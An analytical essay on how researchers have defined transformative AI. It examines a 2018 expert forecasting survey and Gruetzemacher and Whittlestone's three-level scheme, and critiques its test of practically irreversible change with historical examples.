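Forecasters needed a definition of transformative AI that let them predict a date for its arrival. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, defined it as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. Either one general system or many narrow systems working side by side could meet this definition.

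The number made the definition look more exact than it was. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conceded that the definition left "substantial ambiguity" and noted that researchers had not agreed on how much social change the term should require. They therefore asked about five scenarios, which differed in how much work AI could do and whether one system could do it all.

They approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were large general meetings in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The third, in Prague, focused on human-level AI. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 164 completed the survey, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague.

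The questions referred to "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, and never mentioned transformative AI or artificial general intelligence. A lawyer's job, for example, contains many tasks, and AI might be able to do half of them without replacing the lawyer. Respondents first estimated what share of human tasks AI could feasibly do immediately, in five years and in ten years. The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%.

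They then gave the number of years until each scenario had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In every scenario AI had to do the tasks at least as well as a typical person. These were the median answers, in years from 2018:

| What AI can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, using any number of systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, using any number of systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
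| 90% of tasks, using one broadly capable system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, using any number of systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, using one broadly capable system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The first row is closest to the definition, and gives an even chance by about 2028. Karnofsky gave a chance of at least 10% by 2036, eight years later. Unlike his work test, the survey had no cost condition.

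Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For the first row, the mean answer for a 50% chance was 22 years, more than twice the median, because some people gave very late dates. Fifteen respondents gave answers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues took to mean "never" for at least one scenario, and five of them did so for the first. People at the Prague conference expected all five scenarios sooner and were less uncertain. This difference was clear for the four harder scenarios but weaker for the first (p = 0.061). They had chosen to attend a conference on human-level AI, so their optimism may partly explain why they were there.

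Respondents may also not have thought carefully about probabilities. The survey included four questions about events that might happen within about three years, such as the arrival of highly autonomous cars. Of the 157 respondents the researchers classed as experts, 41 gave at least one of these events a chance of exactly 0% or 100%.

A larger problem is that the questions did not match the definition. Respondents estimated when AI could feasibly do certain tasks, but the definition requires AI to replace people and transform society, which might happen much later. Half of all tasks may also be much less than half of all work. Suppose paid work consists of ten tasks, nine of which take up 5% of working hours each and the tenth 55%. AI that can do five of the smaller tasks would do half the tasks but only a quarter of the work, measured in hours.

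Gruetzemacher and colleagues still concluded that people should treat continued progress as something that "will have transformative societal impact by the end of the decade", although they wrote in the same section that their study supported no conclusions about economic impact. Their results support the more limited claim that many AI researchers in 2018 expected AI to become technically able to do half of paid tasks within about ten years.

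### A test case: surveillance that entrenches a regime

Suppose a government connects cameras, phone records and payment data, and uses AI to identify people organising a protest before they can meet. Opposition collapses and the ruling party stays in power for generations, while the economy grows just as it would have otherwise.

Americans took this sort of danger seriously. Zhang and Dafoe asked their respondents about thirteen problems of AI governance, and AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties was among the four that ranked highest for likelihood and importance together. Whether the surveillance system is transformative depends on the definition and, for some definitions, on how far it spreads:

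| Definition | In one country | Across most of the world, lastingly |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | No | Possibly |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Yes, if the shift in power is radical | Yes |
| Horowitz | Only if the AI is more than narrow | Only if the AI is more than narrow |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Probably not | Possibly |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | No | No |

Under Karnofsky's definition, the surveillance system would be transformative only if it drove a transition as large as the industrial revolution. One lasting dictatorship would be far too small a change, since history has had many long-lived regimes. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might be large enough, as Muehlhauser suggested. Zhang and Dafoe's comparison gives much the same result, except that the system would qualify as soon as its long-term effects might be that large.

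Dafoe's definition is the only one that clearly covers the single-country case, because citizens there have lost power to their rulers. But he did not say how many people a change must affect, so it is unclear whether a country of one million would be enough. His comparison with the nuclear revolution suggests he had larger changes in mind.

For Horowitz, whether AI is transformative depends on whether it is general, whatever happens to the regime. He treated image recognition as narrow AI, including the Pentagon's Project Maven, which analyses video from drones. Even if a government combined several such tools to get the same results as a single general system, only the general system would count as transformative AI.

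The 50% threshold excludes the surveillance system in both cases, because police officers, informers and censors do far less than half of all economically useful work. If the same AI also took over most office and factory jobs, Gruetzemacher and colleagues would count it as transformative because of those jobs, not because of the dictatorship.

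## Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels, 2019 to 2022

If used in only one country, the surveillance system is transformative under Dafoe's definition but not under Karnofsky's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to end this kind of confusion by sorting the changes AI might cause into three named levels. Ross Gruetzemacher had led the expert survey that set the threshold at half of all work, and Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They put the first version of their paper online in 2019 and revised it twice before the journal *Futures* published it in 2022.

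Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone preferred "transformative AI" to "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" because those terms direct attention to humanlike or very general systems, although less capable ones might also change society a great deal. But a term that covers so many systems can easily be vague, and they found all four existing definitions ambiguous. Dafoe did not say how large a change had to be to count as "radical", and Horowitz's middle ground was very wide. Karnofsky, and Zhang and Dafoe, named historical events but left readers to work out what would make a change comparable to those events.

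Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that people who made these comparisons had not engaged with the historical and economic literature on technological change. They start their own argument with that literature.

### What they took from economic history

Much of that work is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the steam engine. Most people would agree that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations, but economists do not generally count nuclear weapons or nuclear power as general-purpose technologies, because neither has enough different uses. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concluded that a technology can be transformative through an extreme effect on one important part of life.

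They also drew on theories of long waves, which the economists Nikolai Kondratiev and Joseph Schumpeter developed in the 1920s and 1930s. A long wave is an extended period of fast growth that begins when several related inventions arrive close together. Robert Ayres, a later writer on the subject, counted five such transformations, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone matched with general-purpose technologies:

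| Period | Main changes | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | Coal replaces water power on a large scale | Steam power |
| 1825–1850 | Steam power spreads to textiles and railways | Factories, railways |
| 1860–1900 | Steel, mechanised manufacturing, lighting, telephones, motors | Electricity, internal combustion engine |
| 1930–1950 | Synthetic materials and electronics | Mass production |
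| From about 1980 | Computers and telecommunications converge | Computer, internet |

Ayres treated the first two as equivalent to the first industrial revolution, and the third as possibly equivalent to what some historians call the second.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put the agricultural and industrial revolutions in a class above all the individual waves and called them "production revolutions". The agricultural revolution took people from hunting and gathering to large settled societies. The industrial revolution brought mechanised manufacturing and unprecedented population growth and gains in living standards. Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed many parts of life, but in their view neither alone changed the nature of civilisation as farming did or affected measures of well-being as much as the industrial revolution did.

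To show the size of the gap, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted world output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years. Both lines turn sharply upward at the industrial revolution, even on a logarithmic scale. The plot adds little independent evidence to Muehlhauser's chart, because they took their war-making scores from the same historian, Ian Morris, and cited Muehlhauser's earlier writing on the subject.

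Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "industrial revolution" to cover both the arrival of steam and coal in Britain between about 1750 and 1850 and the whole shift to lasting growth that followed. Electricity and the internal combustion engine arrived during that shift and contributed to it, so when they say the industrial revolution was more significant than electricity, they are partly comparing a whole with one of its parts.

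They partly acknowledged this in the 2020 revision, where they wrote that there was no consensus that any single technology had ever caused a change as large as a production revolution. Historians disagree about whether steam power did. These changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, perhaps combined with other social factors. They suggested that AI might be an exception because it is less a single technology than a method that produces many, including language processing, computer vision and several kinds of robot. A production revolution might come from one AI system or from a cluster of them.

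### Practically irreversible change

Nuclear weapons, electricity and the industrial revolution differ greatly in scale, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that each irreversibly changed the course of human life. They made irreversibility the core of their idea of transformation and took their account of it from environmental economics.

In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) complained that writers on decision-making had defined reversibility poorly. He was concerned with large public decisions, above all about climate change. He defined reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore how well a system performs its function. It comes in degrees, with complete irreversibility at the far end of the scale. A change's position on that scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it would cost to revoke, and whether something else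 could substitute for what is lost.

Suppose a city closes its tram network. Reopening it is cheap in the first year, while the tracks and trams are still there. Thirty years later, the city has torn up the tracks and built houses on part of the route, so reopening would be very expensive. The cost of revoking a decision therefore depends on when somebody tries to do it. Whether a substitute exists depends on what people valued. A good bus service replaces the trams for somebody who only wants to get to work, but not for somebody who loved the trams themselves. For this reason, Verbruggen made substitutability depend on how much weight people give to a thing's function and to its identity.

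Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used these variables to define an irreversible change as one that lasts a long time, is extremely hard or impossible to undo, and creates, destroys or damages something whose function nothing else could serve. The word "creates" matters for technology because electricity, for example, transformed society mainly through what it added.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone then weakened the definition to require only practical irreversibility, because it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources it has. For example, it is physically possible for the world to give up electricity, but no group has the means to bring that about and replace what electricity does.

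The test applies only once a change exists or has occurred. A footnote explains that this excludes changes still under way or merely expected. For example, a determined government might have been able to keep electricity out of its country's homes and factories early in the technology's history. This does not mean that electricity fails the test, because the change was still in progress.

A technology's effects can be practically irreversible because people come to depend on what it makes possible or because it changes their incentives. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that trying to eliminate electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because health care and international trade rely on it. Nuclear weapons changed what great powers risk by going to war with one another, and governments would still know how to build the weapons even if they dismantled every warhead.

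Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone relate both of these to what economists call lock-in. Once enough people use a technology for some purpose, switching to another becomes extremely difficult, even if the first choice was partly an accident. Their mildest example is the QWERTY keyboard, patented for typewriters in 1878 and still the most widely used layout about 140 years later. Economists have argued for decades about whether QWERTY is worse than its rivals, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take no position on this because they care only whether society can change course.

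The keyboard also shows why a lasting change is not enough. It is hard to replace, but it changed far less than nuclear weapons did, so the definitions need a way to describe how much has changed.

### The three definitions

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe a change by its breadth, meaning how many aspects of life it reaches, and its extremity, meaning how large it is for its period. The period matters because societies have differed so much in size and wealth. By Muehlhauser's estimates, an extra $100 of output per person could have doubled world output before 1800, but would have raised it by only 1.5% in 2000.

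With these dimensions and practically irreversible change, they define the following levels:

- **Narrowly transformative AI** is any AI technology or application with the potential to lead to practically irreversible change mainly in one domain or sector, such as warfare. The historical analogue is nuclear weapons.
- **Middle-level transformative AI** is any AI technology or application with the potential to lead to practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society. The analogues are electricity and the internal combustion engine. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call this level simply "transformative AI", the name Karnofsky had given to something much larger.
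- **Radically transformative AI** meets the definition of the middle level and also has the potential to radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse social trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

One technology could pass through all three levels. If armies built swarms of cheap drones that chose their own targets, and no country could defend itself without them, the change in warfare would be practically irreversible and the swarms would be narrowly transformative. If engineers then used the same methods to run farm machines, lorries, warehouses and building sites, until cities could no longer feed or supply themselves without them, the technology would reach the middle level. It would become radically transformative if it later made food, housing and medical care so cheap that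 life expectancy and output per person rose as steeply as they did after 1800.

The levels vary in both breadth and extremity, so they do not simply run from small effects to large ones. The second level is broader than the first, and the third is mainly more extreme than the second. A narrowly transformative system can be extreme within its domain, as nuclear weapons were, and might do more harm than a middle-level technology that changes everyone's life moderately. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone stress that every level could bring very good or very bad outcomes.

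The third definition includes the second, so any radically transformative AI also belongs to the middle level. Radically transformative AI therefore cannot be more likely than middle-level transformative AI over any given period. The first two levels are not related in this way. AI could reshape most of society without first changing just one domain, or it could transform warfare and nothing else.

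The last clause of the third definition, about reversing what nobody could previously reverse, is coherent because practical irreversibility depends on people's knowledge and resources, and a powerful new technology can add to both. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of inequality between nations. The effects of colonialism have arguably been locked in for a long time in many countries, and people may have thought economic equality virtually impossible until recently. Radically transformative AI might undo that inequality, but it might also entrench it.

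Neither dimension includes speed, which the 2020 revision raises as a separate problem. AI works through computers and networks that are already in place, so it could change society as much as electricity did, but in far less time. With earlier general-purpose technologies, entrepreneurs found new uses for the workers whom machines had replaced. They might not be able to if a change of the same size came much faster. Two technologies at the same level could therefore leave governments with very different problems.

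### The productivity bonus

Change across "most important aspects" of life is hard to observe directly, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer a pervasive increase in productivity as an economic sign that AI has reached the middle level. They call this a "productivity bonus", a phrase from the literature on general-purpose technologies.

The word "pervasive" excludes some increases in productivity growth that would look the same as pervasive ones in national statistics. In an economy of ten equally large industries, each with productivity growing by 1% a year, the average would rise to 1.5% whether AI raised the rate to 6% in only one industry or to 1.5% in all ten. Only the second case suggests a change as broad as electricity's, so an economist would need figures for separate industries to recognise it.

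They give no minimum size for the bonus. If annual productivity growth rose from 1% to 1.5% for thirty years, productivity would end up about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. That would be very valuable, but the change in growth would be far smaller than the one that followed industrialisation. A productivity bonus by itself is therefore no evidence of radically transformative AI.

The productivity bonus also tends to arrive late. In a footnote to their definition of general-purpose technologies, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone explain that productivity often rises significantly only after inventors have made some of the early improvements to a technology and added many complementary innovations. Electric motors, for example, did little for a factory whose managers kept the old layout. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked about this delay, saying that one could see the computer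 age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By 2021 many economists thought AI was going through a similar period.

A missing productivity bonus therefore doesn't show that AI falls short of the middle level, because firms may not have reorganised yet. Even a large bonus would not be conclusive, since the definition requires practically irreversible change and a rise in productivity might fade. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the bonus as an indicator, and their definition contains no productivity threshold.

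Economists were already studying how easily AI or robots could replace labour and other kinds of capital. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested that economists also work out how much substitution each level would involve, which they hoped would make breadth and extremity more objective. In 2020, they argued that effects on other areas of life might matter at least as much as the economic ones.

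### Potential, and the paths they saw in 2021

All three definitions classify a technology by its "potential", meaning what it could lead to, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a vocabulary that people could use to prepare. Nobody can confirm that a change is practically irreversible until it has happened, and by then it is too late to prevent. A government that waited for proof could therefore never use the definitions to decide what to do about a new system.

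Defining transformative AI by its potential also separates the technology from the politics around it. Two governments might own identical surveillance systems, and one might use its system to end all opposition while the other switched it off after a court ruling. If the definition depended on the outcome, the same software would be transformative in one country and not in the other. Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's wording, both systems would count as transformative because both have the potential to end all opposition.

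In their October 2021 text, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also named kinds of AI that might lead to each level. They proposed these as hypotheses for others to debate, before most people had used a chatbot.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave mass surveillance and drone swarms as examples of narrowly transformative AI. Surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, and drone swarms could change warfare in something like the way nuclear weapons did. Each mainly affects a single domain, politics or war.

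For the middle level they looked to two lines of research, one of which was offline reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. This works in a game, where mistakes do no harm, but not in a hospital or a power station. An offline method instead learns from records of past decisions by people or machines. The main difficulty is that the program may overestimate how well an action absent from the records would turn out, and so choose it. Researchers had begun to deal with this by making the program lower its estimates for unfamiliar actions. If such methods became reliable, any organisation with good records could use them, so the effects might be broad.

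The other line was scaled language models, which predict text and improve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, without further training. Because one system could attempt many kinds of work with language, it looked like the beginning of a general-purpose technology. OpenAI researchers had also found that prediction errors fell predictably as models grew, which gave reason to expect better systems.

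Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested that AI could become radically transformative by being able to do most economically relevant tasks. This is close to Karnofsky's work test, but Karnofsky counts a system that passes the test as transformative by definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead define the level by the change that might follow, and treat the capability as one way of reaching it. They expected some people to doubt that even human-level AI could match the industrial revolution on its own, and others to predict change on that scale before AI reached human level.

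Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left open whether the lower levels would come first. The domestication of plants and steam power were single important technologies that came before the much larger changes of farming and industrialisation. Nuclear weapons did not lead to broader change, at least not directly. A sudden advance might also bring radical change without a smaller change first as a warning. Policy-makers would have time to learn from an electricity-like stage if one came first, but they would have to prepare beforehand for a sudden advance. The two researchers recommended planning for both possibilities.

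### From two levels to three

The 2019 preprint had a different title, *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, and only two levels. It distinguished transformative AI, with effects on the scale of earlier general-purpose technologies, from radically transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It had no separate level for AI that transformed warfare and little else, although Dafoe and Horowitz had both already written about AI's effects on military power.

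By the 2020 revision, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had added narrowly transformative AI, making three levels. The revision's conclusion describes the middle level as potential for "practically irreversible societal and economic change across all of society". That is broader change than the definition requires, which is change in most important aspects of life. The same loose phrase remains in the conclusion of the 2021 text. The definition would include a technology that changed work, transport, medicine and communication but hardly affected religion or family life, while the phrase, read literally, would exclude it.

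The forecasts changed more between these two texts than the levels did. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone called middle-level transformative AI the most neglected topic in discussions of AI's effects, because most people wrote about either immediate problems or superintelligence. They said it was more likely to occur over the next decade, perhaps with little warning, and cited a survey led by Gruetzemacher. In 2021, they called it "a particularly neglected topic" and said its arrival within a decade seemed plausible, possibly through offline reinforcement learning and language models, citing Grace and colleagues' survey instead.

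Neither survey gives a probability for the middle level, because both asked when machines could do people's work, not how broad or lasting the effects would be.

The article in *Futures* has the same abstract as the 2021 preprint and keeps the three levels. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone present the levels as an aid to strategic foresight, which means planning for several possible futures without claiming to know which will happen. Definitions based on potential suit that aim better than a dated forecast does.

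### How the levels match older terms

Anyone who reads these papers alongside Karnofsky's has to translate, because the same name refers to different levels.

| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's level | Historical analogue | In Karnofsky's terms | In Dafoe's terms (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Nuclear weapons | Too small, unless it drives a much larger transition | Transformative, if the change in welfare, wealth or power is radical |
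| Middle-level transformative AI (their "transformative AI") | Electricity, internal combustion engine | Too small | Transformative, if the change is radical |
| Radically transformative AI | Agricultural and industrial revolutions | Transformative AI | AI with "revolutionary impacts" |

Open Philanthropy's explanation supports matching Karnofsky's concept to the third level. Muehlhauser wrote that the transition after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Historians usually associate the second with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose as analogues for their middle level. A change of that size would therefore fall short of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

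Dafoe's intermediate meaning of "transformative" covers parts of both lower levels. He compared the changes he had in mind with the nuclear revolution, the analogue for the first level, and a shift as broad as electricity's could plausibly be radical too. In his footnote, he reserved "revolutionary" for changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But he did not require a change to be hard to reverse, so a radical loss of welfare that a later government could repair might meet his definition but fall outside all three levels. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thank Dafoe, among others, for comments on their drafts.

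The third level is close to Karnofsky's concept but not identical. Karnofsky's Definition 1 requires AI to bring about the transition, while radically transformative AI needs only the potential to do so. If AI could do most paid work but governments restricted it to a few licensed industries, it would not meet Definition 1. It might still be radically transformative, because the larger change could follow if governments lifted the restrictions. In this respect, the third level is closer to the work test in Definition 2.

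The same type of technology can also fall at different levels, depending on its effects. Karnofsky listed surveillance and autonomous weapons among the technologies that might drive a transition as large as the industrial revolution, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used surveillance and drone swarms to illustrate their lowest level. They had different effects in mind. Surveillance that protects a few regimes from protest changes mainly politics, whereas surveillance that helps sustain a permanent worldwide dictatorship could change nearly every part of life.

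The shared name causes the most trouble when people compare forecasts. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote in 2021 that transformative AI might plausibly arrive within ten years. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone meant AI with the potential to change society about as much as electricity had. A reader who assumed they used Karnofsky's definition could wrongly conclude that they thought a new industrial revolution might begin by 2031.

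## How well the test of practically irreversible change sorts cases

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone based their levels on the history of technology. Old technologies are good test cases for the levels because historians know how the resulting changes turned out.

| Technology | Could anyone undo the change? | Breadth | Extremity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | Probably, but few people want to | Narrow | Slight | None |
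| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | Narrow, unless there is a nuclear war | Great | Narrowly transformative |
| Civil nuclear power | Yes, and some countries have | Narrow | Moderate | None |
| Steam engine | No, although most of the engines have gone | Broad | Great, in combination with other technologies | At least the middle level |

### The keyboard

Typists learn the QWERTY layout because keyboards have it, and manufacturers build it because typists know it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call the layout "very unlikely to change", but it is not practically irreversible. Their test concerns what a motivated group could do, and hardly anyone is motivated to replace QWERTY. A determined government could probably require a new layout and pay for the retraining. Sweden made a harder change in 1967, when it moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight. QWERTY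 also has functional equivalents, such as France's AZERTY.

A better example of a trivial but irreversible change is a fire that destroys the only copy of a minor poet's last notebook. Nobody can restore the notebook, yet society carries on as before. Irreversibility therefore isn't enough to make a change transformative.

The definition of narrowly transformative AI does not fully deal with this problem, because it sets no minimum size. If nobody could ever replace QWERTY, the layout would arguably have transformed typing. Requiring an extreme effect on an important part of life would exclude QWERTY.

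### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

A country can give up its own nuclear weapons, as South Africa did with its six around 1990, but it still faces other countries that have them. Even if every nuclear state disarmed, a government losing a war might order new weapons. The change nuclear weapons made to warfare is therefore very hard to undo.

When Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare nuclear weapons with electricity, they switch to the phrase "nuclear power" and say that its effects were mostly on infrastructure and the military. But power stations should be judged separately from nuclear weapons, because countries have closed them. Italy shut its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum. Germany, which got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000, shut its last three in 2023. Giving up nuclear power can be reversed too, as in Japan, which stopped all its reactors after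 the Fukushima accident of 2011 and began restarting some in 2015.

Italians and Germans still had electricity because other kinds of power station also produce it, but a country that gave up electricity itself would have no such substitute.

One effect of nuclear power is irreversible, because its radioactive waste will stay dangerous for many thousands of years. Storing the waste has changed few people's lives, so it does not make nuclear power transformative. But one technology can have both reversible and irreversible effects, so anyone applying the test has to specify which effect they mean.

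### The steam engine

Steam engines helped to make industry and transport dependent on mechanical power. That dependence continued after electric motors and diesel engines, which do the same work better, replaced almost all the steam engines in factories and railways. Steam would fail the test if it applied to the machines themselves rather than to this dependence.

It is harder to say how much of this change steam caused. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned so much coal that people used it mainly to pump water out of mines. James Watt's more efficient engine needed accurately bored cylinders, which John Wilkinson could make from 1775 with a new boring machine. Many early cotton mills ran on water power, and in 1800 water wheels still supplied British industry with more power than steam did.

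Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone doubt that any single technology has caused a production revolution, but they say that steam power seems to have driven the Industrial Revolution at first. Both statements can be true, because a technology can start a process it could not complete alone.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition of radically transformative AI does not say how much of the change a technology has to cause. If it must cause all of the change, the steam engine doesn't qualify, and perhaps no technology ever has. If a necessary contribution is enough, Wilkinson's boring machine might qualify, though few people would call it radically transformative.

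Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly avoid this problem by allowing a cluster of AI technologies to reach the level together. But the cluster needs limits. A cluster that includes steam, coal, iron, cotton machinery and factories is more or less the industrial revolution itself, so saying that the cluster caused the industrial revolution explains very little.

### Who could reverse a change

The phrase "any motivated group" could mean any one government or company acting alone, or it could include all of humanity acting together.

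If "practically irreversible" means that no single group could reverse a change by acting alone, too many changes count as irreversible. In the early 1980s, no single country could have stopped CFCs, the gases in many refrigerators and spray cans, from damaging the ozone layer. But governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

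If a change counts as reversible whenever all of humanity could reverse it together, too few changes pass the test. Electricity would still pass, but nuclear weapons might not, because all governments together could dismantle them and perhaps inspect one another well enough to prevent rearmament.

The most sensible reading is in between. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone refer to the group's will as well as its knowledge and resources, so a coalition that could realistically form should count, but an imaginary world government should not. The test then depends partly on a political forecast, so someone who considered the ozone damage irreversible in 1980 might have understood the chemistry and been wrong only about diplomacy. Naming the group could avoid some confusion, for example by saying that no single state could reverse a change.

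A small group could undo some changes that took many people to make. Health workers had eradicated smallpox by 1980, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus, and a small group that stole and released it might bring the disease back. Under a literal reading of the test, the eradication is therefore reversible and so not transformative, which seems wrong. To avoid this result, the test could exclude reversals by sabotage.

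### Judging a change before it is complete

The test applies only after a change has happened, but governments need to know a change's level before then. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Governments most needed to classify the change nuclear weapons had made to warfare in 1946, but they could not yet have used the test to do so, because a reasonable person could still have thought that governments might reverse the change.

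The word "potential" is meant to solve this problem. Economists can confirm a recession only after it has begun, but they can estimate the chance of one in advance. Likewise, a researcher can estimate the chance that a new technology will cause practically irreversible change. The accuracy of the classification then depends on the accuracy of the forecast. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that such claims are "likely to be highly subjective and uncertain", and suggest combining the views of many experts.

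Regulators need more certainty than that. LawAI's 2023 review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and discusses what makes a definition suitable for law. One proposed criterion is "ex ante clarity", which means people can tell whether an AI model meets the definition, ideally before anyone deploys or even develops it. The three levels do badly by this criterion, because nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether society will be able to undo its effects decades later.

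But LawAI's review distinguishes definitions for regulating AI from definitions for studying its effects on society, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote mainly for the second purpose. Easily measured thresholds have problems too. In the 1990s American export controls defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the figure six times within a decade.

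### What "potential" lets in

Almost any technology has the potential to change society irreversibly, given enough further invention. The first electric motors of the 1830s had the potential to transform factories, but doing so took decades of work on generators, power lines and the motors themselves.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone apply a strict standard of potential to the surveillance they describe, which needed no new inventions, and a loose one to offline reinforcement learning, which had potential only if researchers could make it reliable. If the definition includes technologies that still depend on such research, it excludes very little.

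A forecaster can make a claim about potential much more precise by adding conditions, a date and a probability. For example, they could say that if governments fully fund surveillance and nobody improves the technology, there is a 20% chance that it will permanently end organised opposition in at least one large country by 2040. People can learn something from disagreeing about that number. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast had a date and a minimum probability, but the three levels have neither.

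### Narrow but extreme change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write in a footnote that breadth and extremity often go together. They say there may be exceptions, but that they use examples in which the two vary together for pragmatic reasons.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give nuclear weapons as an example of the lowest level, "narrowly transformative", but that level also includes any technology that permanently changes one domain by a modest amount. A minister who hears that a new system is only "narrowly transformative" might therefore reasonably conclude that it can wait.

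Nuclear weapons might even belong at the highest level. So far they have mainly changed war and diplomacy, but a full-scale nuclear war could wreck agriculture, trade and medicine, and sharply reduce life expectancy and output, so their potential effects are both broad and extreme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify historical technologies by their actual effects, but define the levels of AI by its potential effects. If they also judged nuclear weapons by their potential effects, they could not use them as the model for the lowest level.

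One defence of the scheme is that very extreme changes seldom stay narrow. A drug that added thirty years to most people's lives would begin as a change in medicine, but would soon affect pensions, careers and families. The defence is weaker for weapons, which can go unused for eighty years, so their effects may stay narrow. Researchers could deal with both cases by rating each possible effect separately. They would then classify nuclear deterrence as a narrow and extreme change that has already happened, and nuclear war as a broad and extreme change that may never happen.

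### Trends that people thought irreversible

The third level includes the reversal of trends that people thought irreversible, so classification depends partly on what people believed. Suppose two countries use the same AI to reverse a long fall in their birth rates. Most experts in the first country had called the fall permanent, while most in the second had expected it to end. The AI did the same thing in both countries, but it would have reversed a trend "thought" irreversible only in the first.

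A simple remedy for this problem is to ask whether anyone could have reversed the trend with the means available before the technology appeared. That is still hard to judge, but experts' pessimism no longer affects the answer. Even a surprising reversal of a minor trend would not reach the third level, which is for change on the scale of a production revolution.

New technology can make old changes reversible, so any judgment that a change is irreversible also needs a date. A dictatorship's surveillance system that is impossible to overcome in 2040 might be easy to evade in 2060 if its opponents have better tools by then.

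### The exclusion of algorithmic bias

In another footnote, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias in computer vision and language systems outside the three levels. They say they are not ignoring the issue, but that such bias has no potential for practically irreversible change. They reason that humanity has made much progress against these biases in the past century, so the biases must be reversible to a significant degree.

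This reason would exclude too many changes. The world has also made much progress in reducing its stock of nuclear warheads, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still regard the change in warfare as practically irreversible. Partial progress does not show that people can undo a whole change.

A better argument for the exclusion is that somebody can usually correct or withdraw a biased system. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 30% of borrowers from one district will default, when the true figure is 10%. The bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, so it lends to nobody there. It then has no repayment records from the district that would reveal the error, which can last for years. But the bank could discover the mistake by lending to a few hundred applicants at random, and a regulator could force it to. The bias may seriously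 and sometimes permanently harm the people it affects, but a motivated group can end the practice.

Excluding biased AI looks much harder to justify if governments or firms use it to decide who may own land, attend good schools or vote. A minority shut out for two generations might lose the wealth and political influence it needed to change the rules. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count surveillance as potentially transformative because it could entrench a regime's power. By the same standard, some uses of biased AI could be narrowly transformative, even if most are not.

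### Whether small changes give warning of large ones

There is little historical evidence on whether AI would reach the lower levels before the third, a question Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left open. Each of the two production revolutions may have begun with one important technology, but two cases are few, and people found the pattern by starting with the revolutions and looking back.

General-purpose technologies have been a poor sign that a production revolution is coming. Of the eight that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list, electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, the computer and the internet all appeared after the industrial revolution was under way, and none has yet started another production revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask why steam led to change on a different scale from electricity, but they do not answer the question. Until someone does,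 if an AI changed society as much as electricity did, governments would have little basis for predicting whether a larger change was coming.

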